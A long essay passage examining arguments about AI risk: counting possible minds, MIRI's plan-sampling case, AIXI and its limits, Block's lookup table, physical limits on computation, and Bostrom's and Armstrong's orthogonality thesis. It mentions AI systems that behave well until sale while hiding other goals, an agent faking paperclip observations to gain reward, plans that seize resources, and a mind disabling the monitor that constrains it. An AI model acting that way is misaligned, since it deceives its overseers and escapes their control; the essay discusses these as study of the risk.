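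But we have good reasons to treat the two sides of a coin alike. They are nearly symmetrical, and people have recorded many flips. We have neither kind of evidence about friendly and unfriendly minds, and we do know something about the direction of the bias, because most builders want an AI that does what they ask and doesn't hurt their customers. The critic in the 2010 discussion made a similar point. People know a lot about how to write useful programs, and he thought "random" was a terrible summary of that knowledge. His opponent doubted how far this knowledge would carry over. He saw today's programs as thoughts taken from our own minds, fixed and easy to control, and expected an interesting AI's programs to keep changing after it was started.

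The principle of indifference can't settle the matter, because it gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are "friendly" and "unfriendly", each gets a probability of one half. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a list of arguments from April 2023, quotes Yudkowsky's reply to people who reason like this: a lottery ticket must either win or lose, but that doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. He is right about lotteries, where we know the organisers sell millions of tickets and give each the same chance. We don't know of any such arrangement for minds, so his reply undermines the argument for one half but gives no reason to put the probability of a friendly mind at one in a million.

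Some pessimists regard their conclusion as barely a prediction. They say they are only declining to single out a small region of possibilities without evidence. They give the example of a process that could take anything from a nanosecond to a century. Someone who knows nothing about its speed should think, roughly, that it is very unlikely to take between one and three years, even though that sounds like a bold claim.

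The example is sound, and it also shows which conclusions from ignorance we can trust. If we spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the time, so that each tenfold increase gets the same share, the chance that the process takes one to three years is about 2.6%. If we spread it evenly over the time itself, the chance is 2%. The two methods nearly agree, so the claim is fairly safe. But the chance that the process takes less than a year is 89% by the first method and 1% by the second. When reasonable methods disagree this much, ignorance doesn't support any particular number.

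A later thought experiment illustrates the pessimists' intuition. A magically powerful AI chooses a constitution for the Earth by generating every possible text of 10,000 English words, discarding those that make no sense or couldn't serve as a constitution, and picking one of the rest by a fair quantum lottery. Most of us would be terrified to live under the result, and the experiment's proposer inferred that most possible constitutions are bad.

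That seems right, but it supports only the first premise. Real constitutions are written by people who have purposes, read earlier constitutions and argue over drafts. One reader objected to the word "randomly", which many people take to mean "with equal chances" when it need only mean "according to some distribution". Another distinguished outcomes that nothing determines from picks among equally probable options, and said that only the second kind of randomness lets us infer "most likely" from "most". He saw no reason to assume equal probabilities, since our aims guide the AIs we build and our limitations restrict them. He called the inference a "random potshot" and only one way of turning possibilities into probabilities.

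The defender then argued that the randomness would come from the builders' choices and mistakes, and his argument no longer depended on the number of possible minds. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "friendly", so builders will use some rule of thumb, and the result may depend on which one. If they train a language model on the writings of benevolent philosophers, the result may depend on which writings they choose. The software may also have bugs, and the designers may fit its parts together in several ways. He conceded that such variation is often harmless. Companies make calculators in many different ways, but we can be sure that all of them will answer 4 when we enter 2 + 2, because the companies know the right answer and can check for it. He doubted that the builders of an AI would be able to check for friendliness.

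### Plans instead of minds

MIRI defends a more careful version of the random draw, using plans instead of minds. The plan is sampled from all the plans that anyone could write down, "weighted by length, in any extant formal language", and all we know about it is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run human brains as fast software. MIRI holds that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, chiefly because most plans that succeed at something so hard involve seizing resources and removing obstacles.

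This version avoids several of the difficulties above. It weights plans by length, although MIRI doesn't say exactly how. It appeals to every existing language, which rules out languages invented to favour one plan. It also considers only plans that would succeed, so the useless strings that make up nearly all of the list don't matter. MIRI gives reasons to expect the result in any ordinary language, but nobody has confirmed it by counting the plans.

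The phrase "all we knew" also matters, because in practice we would know something about how the plan was produced. If a taxi driver gives us a route across a city, we have good reason to think it won't pass through a living room, even if most lines between the two places do. MIRI recognises this, and separately claims that current machine learning is on track to produce things that resemble randomly sampled plans more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Training on human text doesn't change its view, because a system can model people well without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud.

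This added claim serves as the second premise, in a form that evidence could support or undermine. It is about what a particular training method produces, so we can't check it by surveying the space of writable plans. MIRI's observation about clouds shows that a good imitator of humans could be very unlike a human inside, but not that such imitators usually are.

### A small target

The case for worry doesn't depend on choosing a mind at random. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said he didn't care which combinations of intelligence and goals were possible "in principle", and asked which were likely in practice. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that a superhuman AI would almost certainly pursue aims that differ from ours, because human values are complex and fragile and people don't yet understand them clearly.

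We can restate this as a claim about skill. Only a small range of goals would be good for us, builders don't yet know how to give an AI a goal in that range, and people rarely hit a small target without knowing how. This doesn't assume that builders choose at random, and it could hold even if they are brilliant and careful and have excellent reasons for every decision. The participant who brought up gibberish books said the argument about AI was incomplete because it lacked a claim like this. To predict that a book will be gibberish, we would need to add the claim that readable books are very difficult to write and that a naive first attempt will almost certainly fail. That is false of books, but he thought people had made the analogous case for AI elsewhere.

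Space flight is a better comparison than literature, because engineers there know a great deal and still fail. According to Adler's review of the same title, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares controlling a superintelligence to the most difficult space missions, but says it is harder. When a spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere, its engineers have tested it only in conditions that approximate the real ones. NASA had already landed three craft on Mars when it lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. To estimate that lander's chances, its engineers needed to know how well their tests matched the conditions it would meet. It didn't help to know that a probe launched in a random direction would almost never reach Mars.

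The same is true of the claim that the target is small. A thief who knows nothing about a safe's six-digit code and gets one try has a one in a million chance of opening it, whatever system he uses to choose his guess. If he can keep trying and the safe clicks whenever a digit is right, he can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. The target is equally small in both cases, but the clicks make it easy to find, provided that he can hear them and that a wrong guess doesn't set off an alarm.

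Goertzel's hopes depend on learning from early systems. In an essay published by IEET, he proposes that people first build simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and helpers for scientists, and study their ethics as well as their thinking before humanity decides whether to go further. He doubts that theory alone could solve the problem, and he expects progress up to the level of a highly intelligent human to be fairly gradual, which would leave time to learn.

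In the discussion of crashing programs, someone who expected a sudden jump in ability pointed out that finished software seldom crashes because programmers test and repair it first, and argued that nobody could do this with an AI that tried to take over the world the first time it ran. Others replied that the first attempts would almost certainly be feeble, so builders would see many failures before they had anything dangerous. One participant found even this discouraging. He said that if the code is so full of bugs that the early versions barely work, it is absurdly unlikely that the first version clever enough to be dangerous will also happen to be friendly.

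MIRI also draws on ordinary engineering to argue for pessimism. Complex software usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't foresee, and secure versions of programs have almost always lagged far behind insecure ones. This evidence is about things people have built, so it bears on the next AI more directly than any count of possible minds. But it describes average software, and engineers do much better when they have time, money and a strong reason to be careful, as they do with aircraft controls.

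Tests can also be informative without being fully reliable. Suppose the thief's hearing is imperfect, so he gets each digit right nine times out of ten, and he can't try the handle until he has chosen all six. His chance of opening the safe is 0.9^6, or about 53%. That is more than 500,000 times better than a blind guess, but he would still set off the alarm nearly half the time.

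## Which minds could be built

The thief at the safe knows that one of the million codes he can dial is correct, but people who want to build a benign AI might not be able to build any benign design, as in the changed version of the catalogue. The designs that frighten them most might also be impossible to build. To find out, they first need to decide what counts as possible.

### Five grades of possibility

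We can sort minds into five classes, each more demanding than the one before:

1. A describable mind has a description that contains no contradiction.
2. A computable mind is one whose behaviour some program would produce on a computer with unlimited time and memory.
3. A realisable mind is one that some arrangement of the matter and energy in our universe could run, whoever assembled it.
4. A buildable mind is one that particular people could make, with a particular budget and techniques they can already foresee.
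5. A likely mind is one that those people probably will make.

A realisable mind is one that some process in the universe could assemble, while a buildable mind is one that the people we have named could build. Likelihood is a matter of degree, so a full account of the likely minds would be a probability distribution, such as the one that defines a trained-in class. Everyday phrases often don't distinguish between these classes. For example, AI Alignment Forum's *Mind Space* defines its subject as the exploration of all minds that could possibly exist, which could refer to any of the first three classes.

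The classes fit inside one another only if a computer could reproduce whatever physics does. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no program following fixed rules could establish. If he is right, human minds are realisable but not computable. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds Penrose's replies to his critics unconvincing. One criticism is that mathematicians don't recognise such truths reliably, since some, including Gottlob Frege, have been wrong about whether their own systems were consistent.

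Goertzel, stcredzero and a commenter in a later argument about goals have each proposed one of the narrower classes. Goertzel complains that it is unclear how the orthogonality thesis relates to "the class of systems realizable in our physical universe". He writes that, according to classical thermodynamics, your head could in principle turn into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but we don't spend much time worrying about it. The chicken is physically realizable and we ignore it only because it is so improbable, so the example supports a narrower class than the one he names.

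In 2012, the LessWrong reader stcredzero proposed the buildable class by asking about the AIs that a few tens of thousands of researchers might produce. This class leaves out designs that are too complex or too alien for anyone to invent soon. It contains a finite number of AIs, but stcredzero suggested that they might be scattered across a large region of design space, so even a small class could be varied. The discussion left open how far the class overlaps with the minds that natural selection could produce, and nobody offered a compelling argument either way.

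The commenter came closest to describing the likely class. He wrote that superintelligence requires long and complex technological development, which acts as a "narrow socio-economic filter". He expected the goals that pass through it to be achievable and economically useful, and to cluster around making profits and serving human values. The filter is a good reason to expect an AI's goals to have some connection to its makers' goals. But customers and investors can select only for what they observe, so two systems with different goals will pass equally easily if they behave identically until the sale. A system that pursued profit above everything else could also pass, and it might treat people badly.

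### AIXI and its bounded version

Computability rules out AIXI, the ideal agent that Yudkowsky put at the edge of his map. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that deals with its environment in turns. In each turn it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know what the environment is like, so it takes account of every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, as Solomonoff did. Its next action is:

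next action = arg max_a max_p Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q)

The sum Σ runs over every program q that would have produced all the agent's experience so far, given its past actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. A policy p is a plan for what to do in every situation. The formula includes only policies that fit the agent's past actions and take action a next. V(p, q) is the total reward the agent would receive from now until the end of its planning period if it followed policy p in environment q. The "arg max" is the action with the highest result.

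Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 4 to 1. A bold policy would earn 5 if the shorter program is the real environment and nothing if the longer one is. A cautious policy would earn 3 in the first case and 10 in the second. With weights of 4 and 1, the bold policy scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 20 and the cautious one scores 4 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 22, so AIXI takes the first action of the cautious policy.

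The real formula sums over infinitely many programs instead of two. Many of them run forever without producing the next observation. Turing's result on the halting problem means no general method can identify all of these, so no computer can calculate the sum exactly.

Computers can nevertheless approach some incomputable quantities. A program's answers may get closer and closer to the right one as it runs, although we can never be sure how close they are. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI as usually defined cannot be approximated even in this way. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either would do, it is difficult to establish that they are tied. Another is that, when the agent plans for an unlimited future, the usual definition of value assumes that it survives forever. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles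 by changing the definition of value and accepting an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. A computer can approach this version of AIXI, but nobody can say in advance how long it must run.

If AIXI's lifetime is a fixed number of turns, there are only finitely many distinct policies, so some ordinary program would do exactly what AIXI does. AIXI with a fixed lifetime is therefore computable in a technical sense, though there is no general method for finding the program.

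Hutter's solution is AIXItl, which a computer could run. It considers programs of up to l bits that are proven not to overestimate their reward, runs each for up to t steps per turn, and follows the one with the highest estimate. He describes AIXItl as effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes stronger computable variants.

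The difficulty is the computing time, which is on the order of t × 2^l steps per turn. Set-up takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs the system has to search, according to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose t is a million and l is 100 bits, which is enough to store a 12-letter word. Each turn then takes about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. A useful program is much longer than 100 bits, and every extra bit doubles the time.

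### A mind that is only a table

The philosopher Ned Block describes a much simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. Block concludes that the machine could pass a test of conversation but has "the intelligence of a toaster".

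McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a table-lookup program for a test in which the judge may type up to 500 characters per turn. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (26 letters, a space, a comma, a full stop and a question mark), there are 30^500 messages of 500 characters, or about 4 × 10^738, and the table needs a reply to each. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. At one atom per entry, that is enough to cover every message of 54 characters, such as "What time does the next train to Edinburgh leave, Tom?"

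That covers only the judge's first message. To cover a second message of the same length, the table needs about 10^1,477 entries. Leaving out gibberish would still leave the table too large, and a judge could expose the machine at once by typing some. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit of information per letter, about 10^150 of the possible first messages would read like English, which is 10^70 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

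The table is therefore describable and computable, but it cannot be built. Its size depends on physics as well as arithmetic. Block imagines a world where matter is infinitely divisible and ever smaller creatures could keep extending the tapes inside a man-sized machine. We have no reason to think our world is like that.

Aaronson uses a table of this kind to show why the time and memory a computation needs matter to philosophy. He allows two people to exchange a generous 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. The table of possible exchanges is unimaginably large but finite, so some computer program could produce the right replies. The limits of what is computable therefore can't show that no computer could pass such a test. Anyone who claims that none could must argue that every program that would pass needs too much time or memory, or is too hard to find.

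The crucial difference is between exponential and polynomial growth in the memory or computing a program needs. When the judge's message doubles from 500 characters to 1,000, the number of entries in the table is squared. If a program's needs instead grew with the square of the message's length, which is polynomial growth, doubling the length would only quadruple them. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a table reduces computing to a minimum by using enough memory. This table would need far more memory than the universe could provide.

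Aaronson considers the possibility that every program able to converse like a person needs exponential computing resources. In 2011 he knew of no compelling evidence for this. The human brain was already a reason to doubt it, because it can converse using about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Today's chatbots are another reason, because they hold long conversations on ordinary computer hardware.

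Considering only minds that could be built, rather than all those that can be described, can therefore rule out a design while leaving nearly all its behaviour possible. Aunt Bertha, an ordinary person, could give the same replies as the table. If those replies were harmful, we would still have reason to worry about them even though nobody could build the table.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for human conversation might exist, but that finding it might take exponential resources. Such a mind would be realisable but perhaps not buildable, because nobody would manage to write the program. Chatbots are evidence against this for conversation, but it might still be true of other abilities.

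### Energy, memory and signal delay

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates the limits that physics places on a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule seconds. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second and store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

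Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one in 10^10 operations produced an error, the machine would have to radiate about 4 × 10^26 watts to get rid of the errors, slightly more than the Sun radiates. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee of ever reaching these limits. For a less extreme computer, made of ordinary matter and storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, he puts the limit at about 10^40 operations a second.

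Even that is far more than a brain seems to use. If each of 10^14 synapses passes on ten signals a second, a brain handles about 10^15 signals a second, which is smaller by a factor of 10^25. Each signal may involve many elementary operations, but the gap would still be enormous. Goertzel also thinks that human brains are nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter and energy that physics allows.

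Heat is a tighter constraint in practice. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Computers could in principle avoid this heat by using only reversible operations, which lose no information, although Lloyd expects any real computer to give off some.

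Even these enormous limits make little difference when the computation a method needs grows exponentially. Lloyd's extreme computer could make the AIXItl decision described above in about two millionths of a billionth of a second with programs of up to 100 bits, but it would need about 2 × 10^256 seconds with programs of up to 1,000 bits. Physical limits therefore rule out methods that try every possibility, but still allow minds far more capable than ours.

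Large minds face another limit, because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R, where c is the speed of light. Even in Lloyd's one-litre computer, a bit could flip about 10^10 times while a signal crossed it. Light would take about 0.04 seconds to cross a mind the size of the Earth, and a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes about 130 million cycles in that time. A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes.

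A mind spread over such distances would have to let its parts act on their own. Suppose half of a mind is on Earth and half is on Mars, and they share an account containing $100. If each half sees a bargain at $80 and buys it immediately, the mind overspends before either half hears from the other. It could avoid this by giving each half $50 in advance, but then neither could afford the bargain. It could also make one half wait for permission, but then that half would miss the bargain.

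Divided control of this kind makes a large mind slower to coordinate. Engineers could still give all the parts the same final goal, though parts that learn from different experiences might develop different goals. A dangerous mind could also avoid most of the delay by being small.

### Doing well with limited resources

AIXItl outperforms every agent restricted to t steps per turn, but it uses far more than t steps itself, so it is no help to someone whose computer can manage only t. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes the machine as given. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better, on average, in the same environment:

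best program = arg max over programs that run on machine M of V(program, M, E)

Here V is the program's expected score on machine M in environment E. The formula resembles AIXI's, but it maximizes over programs instead of actions, so the time a program spends computing automatically counts against it.

We can't tell which method a good designer would use until we know the machine it will run on. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail-sorting machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a letter arrives every second. A careful method reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds per letter, so it sorts only about a third of the letters correctly. A quick method reads 90% correctly and takes one second per letter, so it is much better. On a machine three times as fast, the careful method can keep up and becomes the better choice.

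Most buildable minds will therefore rely on approximation and rules of thumb, especially for hard problems. A chess program can't examine every possible game, so it searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good each position is. Block adds that human thinking may also use methods that need exponentially more computation as problems get longer, and may succeed only because our problems are short enough. A buildable mind could likewise use exhaustive search on small problems.

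Limits on resources also affect a mind's internal structure. Aaronson reports that several writers have answered arguments based on giant tables by saying that if a compact, efficient program can converse like a person, it must represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. He finds this reply interesting but takes no position on whether such a program would be conscious. McDermott is less willing to dismiss the table, which he thinks could be an optimised version of a program that models a mind. Both views allow us to expect more internal structure in buildable minds than in describable ones.

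It is less clear whether buildable minds would be consistent. In *Most Minds are Irrational*, a 2024 post, David Manheim considers someone who would pay two dollars for a candy bar but would sell one for a dollar. By repeating these trades, this person would lose all his money. Economists call this a money pump, and a mind can avoid it only if its preferences aren't circular.

Manheim counts how many sets of preferences pass this test. With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and a mind could prefer either item in each pair, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. Only k! of them (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) put the items in a consistent order.

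| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Consistent sets | Share that are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Manheim gives a similar estimate for chess. If a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns, and only one is best each time, about one in 10^60 ways of playing is perfect. Both estimates are proportions of a wide class in which all combinations count equally, and Manheim acknowledges that they depend heavily on that choice. If he had counted only orderings of the items, every mind in the class would have been consistent. He also writes that we really want to know about the likely or plausible agents, and suggests looking at those that optimisation processes produce.

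Limited memory is one reason to expect more consistency than his table suggests. Storing a separate preference for every pair of 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 entries, while storing a score for each outcome takes only 1,000. A mind that uses scores also can't have circular preferences, because a higher score always beats a lower one. Builders who are short of memory therefore have a reason to use scores, even if they don't know about money pumps.

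But limited time can make preferences circular again. Suppose a shopper compares phones by a quick rule, preferring whichever is better on at least two of price, battery and camera. Phone A is the cheapest, followed by B and C. B has the best battery, followed by C and A, and C has the best camera, followed by A and B. The shopper then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Weighing the three features properly would avoid this but take more thought.

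We shouldn't expect a mind that could be built to be as consistent as AIXI or as inconsistent as a random set of preferences. Training can remove circular preferences that cost a system money during training, while leaving those that nobody tested.

We can't infer from this whether limited minds are safer. A mind that can't calculate the consequences of every statement might follow the simple rule of never lying, or the equally simple rule of telling people what they want to hear. Arguments about ideal agents, including arguments that they would behave well, may not apply to such a mind.

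### Hard cases

Some minds that often appear in arguments about AI are hard to classify, usually because their descriptions leave out something important. In this table, "buildable" means that people could build the mind over the next few decades.

| Mind | Computable | Realisable | Buildable | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI with no limit on its lifetime | No | No | No | No |
| Table of replies to every 500-character message | Yes | No | No | No |
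| Simulation of a person, particle by particle | Probably | Doubtful | No | No |
| Emulation of a brain, neuron by neuron | Probably | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Approximate paperclip maximiser | Yes | Very probably | Disputed | Disputed |
| Mind that only another AI could design | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Only with an AI's help | Uncertain |

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain, and its place in the table depends on its level of detail. Block imagines a computer that follows every elementary particle in someone's body, and he accepts that the laws of nature may not allow it. Just storing the particles' positions and speeds for a 70-kilogram person would take a computer weighing seven tonnes, assuming 100 bits per atom and one atom of memory for each bit. The computer would also have to calculate how the particles affect one another.

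Block thinks a simulation of neurons is closer to being possible, and one based on a complete theory of the person's psychology is closer still. A neuron-level emulation would need to store the strengths of about 10^14 synapses. At four bytes each, that is 400 terabytes, which present storage systems can easily hold. It would be harder to measure all those strengths in a real brain and to learn which other details matter.

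A paperclip maximiser is an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If "maximiser" means that it always finds the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips, out of all possible plans in all possible environments, it has the same problem as AIXI. But an AI could make a great many paperclips without planning perfectly. No known law of physics rules out an approximate maximiser, which would use rules of thumb and make mistakes but still try to turn whatever it could into paperclips.

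Whether people could build an approximate maximiser depends on how well they can give an AI a goal and make it last. Even if they could build one, the socio-economic filter makes it unlikely that they would, because hardly anyone would want one. They might still do so if they tried to build something more sensible and failed, or if they didn't notice what they had made.

The last case in the table is a mind so complicated that only another AI could design it. If the class of buildable minds includes only those that people can design by hand, it excludes this one. But people need software to lay out computer chips with billions of transistors, and we still say that people build those chips. If AI design tools count as foreseeable means, the mind may be buildable even though no person understands its design. Tools that can design their own successors would make the class of buildable minds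 especially hard to forecast.

### Hostile minds

Considering only realisable minds excludes AIXI and the giant table, but not minds that are hostile to people. Some intelligent humans have planned mass murder, so hostile minds of human intelligence are realisable. Lloyd's figures allow for minds far above that level, and the figures are the same whatever a computer is calculating.

A capable program could estimate how many people each available plan would leave alive and well, then carry out the plan with the highest number. A programmer could change one instruction so that it carries out the plan with the lowest number instead. The new program would be the same length, use the same memory, and take the same number of steps and release the same heat when choosing a plan. Stuart Armstrong has argued more generally that minds with almost any goal could exist.

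Likewise, if physics allows a hostile program of this kind, it also allows the benevolent one made by changing the same instruction. The two programs may still differ in how easy they are to build and keep running. Most engineers would rather make the benevolent program, and people who recognised the hostile one would try to switch it off. But the benevolent program would do what its engineers want only if they defined "alive and well" correctly, whereas the hostile program could do terrible harm with a very rough definition.

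## Whether minds with any goal could be built

The two programs that differ by one instruction have opposite goals but are otherwise almost identical. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends this to nearly every goal. People who argue about the thesis often mean different things by it: that someone could describe a clever mind with any given goal, that such a mind could exist in our universe, that people could build it, or that they are as likely to build it as any other.

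### What Bostrom's wording allows

Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any" pairing of intelligence level and final goal is possible "in principle". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is narrower than wisdom or reason. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether this is irrational, because the man could still be excellent at planning to get what he prefers.

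The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" weaken the claim much further, because they make it about describable minds, the widest of the five grades of possibility. Showing that some combination is expensive, hard to train, or unwanted by any customer would not refute it.

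Bostrom also argues that the thesis could still be true if people discovered moral facts. Even if understanding such a fact always gave an agent some motive to act on it, the agent could have stronger desires and act on those instead.

### Armstrong's case for minds that could exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to extend the thesis to real machines. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Others are too complex for an agent to function with, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check each time. He excludes both kinds and argues that highly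 intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He doesn't need a separate argument for less intelligent agents, since any agent can be made stupider.

The second exclusion removes more than it seems to. Armstrong posted a 2012 draft online as *General purpose intelligence*, and a reader pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals. There are only countably many finite descriptions, so almost none of these goals can be stated. The reader suggested that Armstrong was really defending the claim that if an agent with a given goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with that goal is possible too.

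Armstrong starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, which would maximise whatever reward signal it received. Any measurable goal can be turned into such a signal. He also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future for an obedient agent inside it. The agent could use the supercomputer to find the action that would best serve its goal, and this would work equally well for any goal.

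The draft had gone further and treated AIXI as able to pursue any goal. A reader objected that AIXI maximises a signal from its senses, not a state of the world, so an AIXI rewarded for each paperclip it saw might do best by faking the sight of paperclips. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction, and the published version refers to measurable goals but sets aside how to measure them. It therefore does not resolve the difference between wanting paperclips and wanting a high reading on a paperclip counter.

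AIXI is impossible in practice, so Armstrong needs a way to get from ideal agents to ones that could be built. He imagines that an agent with unlimited resources and some goal G has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. Because the designer is vastly intelligent, it would find the most effective limited agent for the job. It doesn't matter that nobody could build the designer, because if the designer could succeed, the agent it designed could exist.

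This puts the question vividly but doesn't fully answer it. The designer can only choose among agents that physics allows, so it will succeed only if they include a capable agent with goal G. The agent that best serves a goal also may not have that goal itself. A designer that wanted paperclips might find that the best limited agent for the job was one that loved pleasing its employer and had been told to make paperclips.

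Armstrong therefore puts pressure on anyone who denies the thesis. This person has to say that there is some goal G for which several things are true, including these:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and a great deal of knowledge about AI.
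4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. No pattern of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient mind with goal G.

He thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims, and that the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. He acknowledges that the other claims all follow from the first, so they show how much the first implies but are not separate evidence against it.

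One reader replied that the list makes the denial look bolder than it is, because someone can deny the thesis without naming an impossible goal. As with the robots and their red button, an exception can be very unlikely in any one case and still be likely somewhere among a million cases. This is a good objection to the claim that every goal is possible, but it does little to weaken Armstrong's claim, since he defends only "more or less any" goal and could accept a thousand exceptions in a million.

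### Minds that people could build

Human engineers might be unable to build some minds that could exist. Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AIs of some kind, and offers several ways to give them unusual goals. The easiest applies to an AI with a separate utility function, a component that scores outcomes. Its programmers could replace that component and leave the planning software unchanged. Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks, have no such component.

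He next argues that we could build an AI with a goal similar to any that a person has had, most obviously by copying that person's brain. People have included saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", so this already covers a wide range of goals. Builders could then use rewards to push a goal to an extreme. More speculatively, they might take the mind of a charity worker devoted to saving people she will never meet, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

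A third method relies on a threat. A person held at gunpoint will work hard at nearly anything the gunman wants, and is no less intelligent than before. Armstrong suggests building an AI that combines a simple monitor, which measures progress towards G, with a human-level mind that the monitor will erase if progress stops. This works only for goals that a simple monitor can measure, so it suits counting paperclips better than helping people to flourish. It also works only as long as the threat remains effective. The mind would disable the monitor if it could, unless it had come to adopt the monitor's goal as its own, which Armstrong expects a human-like mind to do.

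For AIs far above the human level, Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence we built could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" means that all the superintelligences we built would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely. It would mean that builders who wanted a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips would fail every time, even if they suspected that superintelligences tend to become moral and used every trick they knew to prevent it. He adds that if builders fail to produce the goal they intended, this is no evidence for convergence, because accidents and bugs could just as well produce a wider range of goals. He admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

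He also considers an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people can build one, they can connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and takes the action that best serves G, so the combined system is a superintelligence with goal G. To reject this conclusion, someone would have to claim that an AI can be superhumanly good at prediction only if it has certain goals and refuses to help with others.

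Armstrong writes that his results "cannot be considered to 'prove'" the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible goals very little. He also expects the first advanced AIs to come from a specific team with specific methods and aims, and he thinks that team will probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". For such a team, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals.

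Armstrong went further in a section of the 2012 draft that is missing from the published paper. He predicted that the thesis would narrow as people learned how AIs work and whether designers can give them the goals they intend. He expected it to have "pretty much collapsed" by the time the first AIs were about to be built. People could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but he thought the AIs they built would probably either have their designers' goals or reflect a few specific kinds of error.

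### Which goals go with which minds

In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel allowed that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis may be true. He proposed an alternative, the "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, different levels of intelligence will be highly correlated with different probability distributions over final goals. His example was a superintelligence whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Because this is a simple operation that doesn't require superintelligence, he thought that such a system, once connected to the real world, would very likely end up pursuing something "less idiotic".

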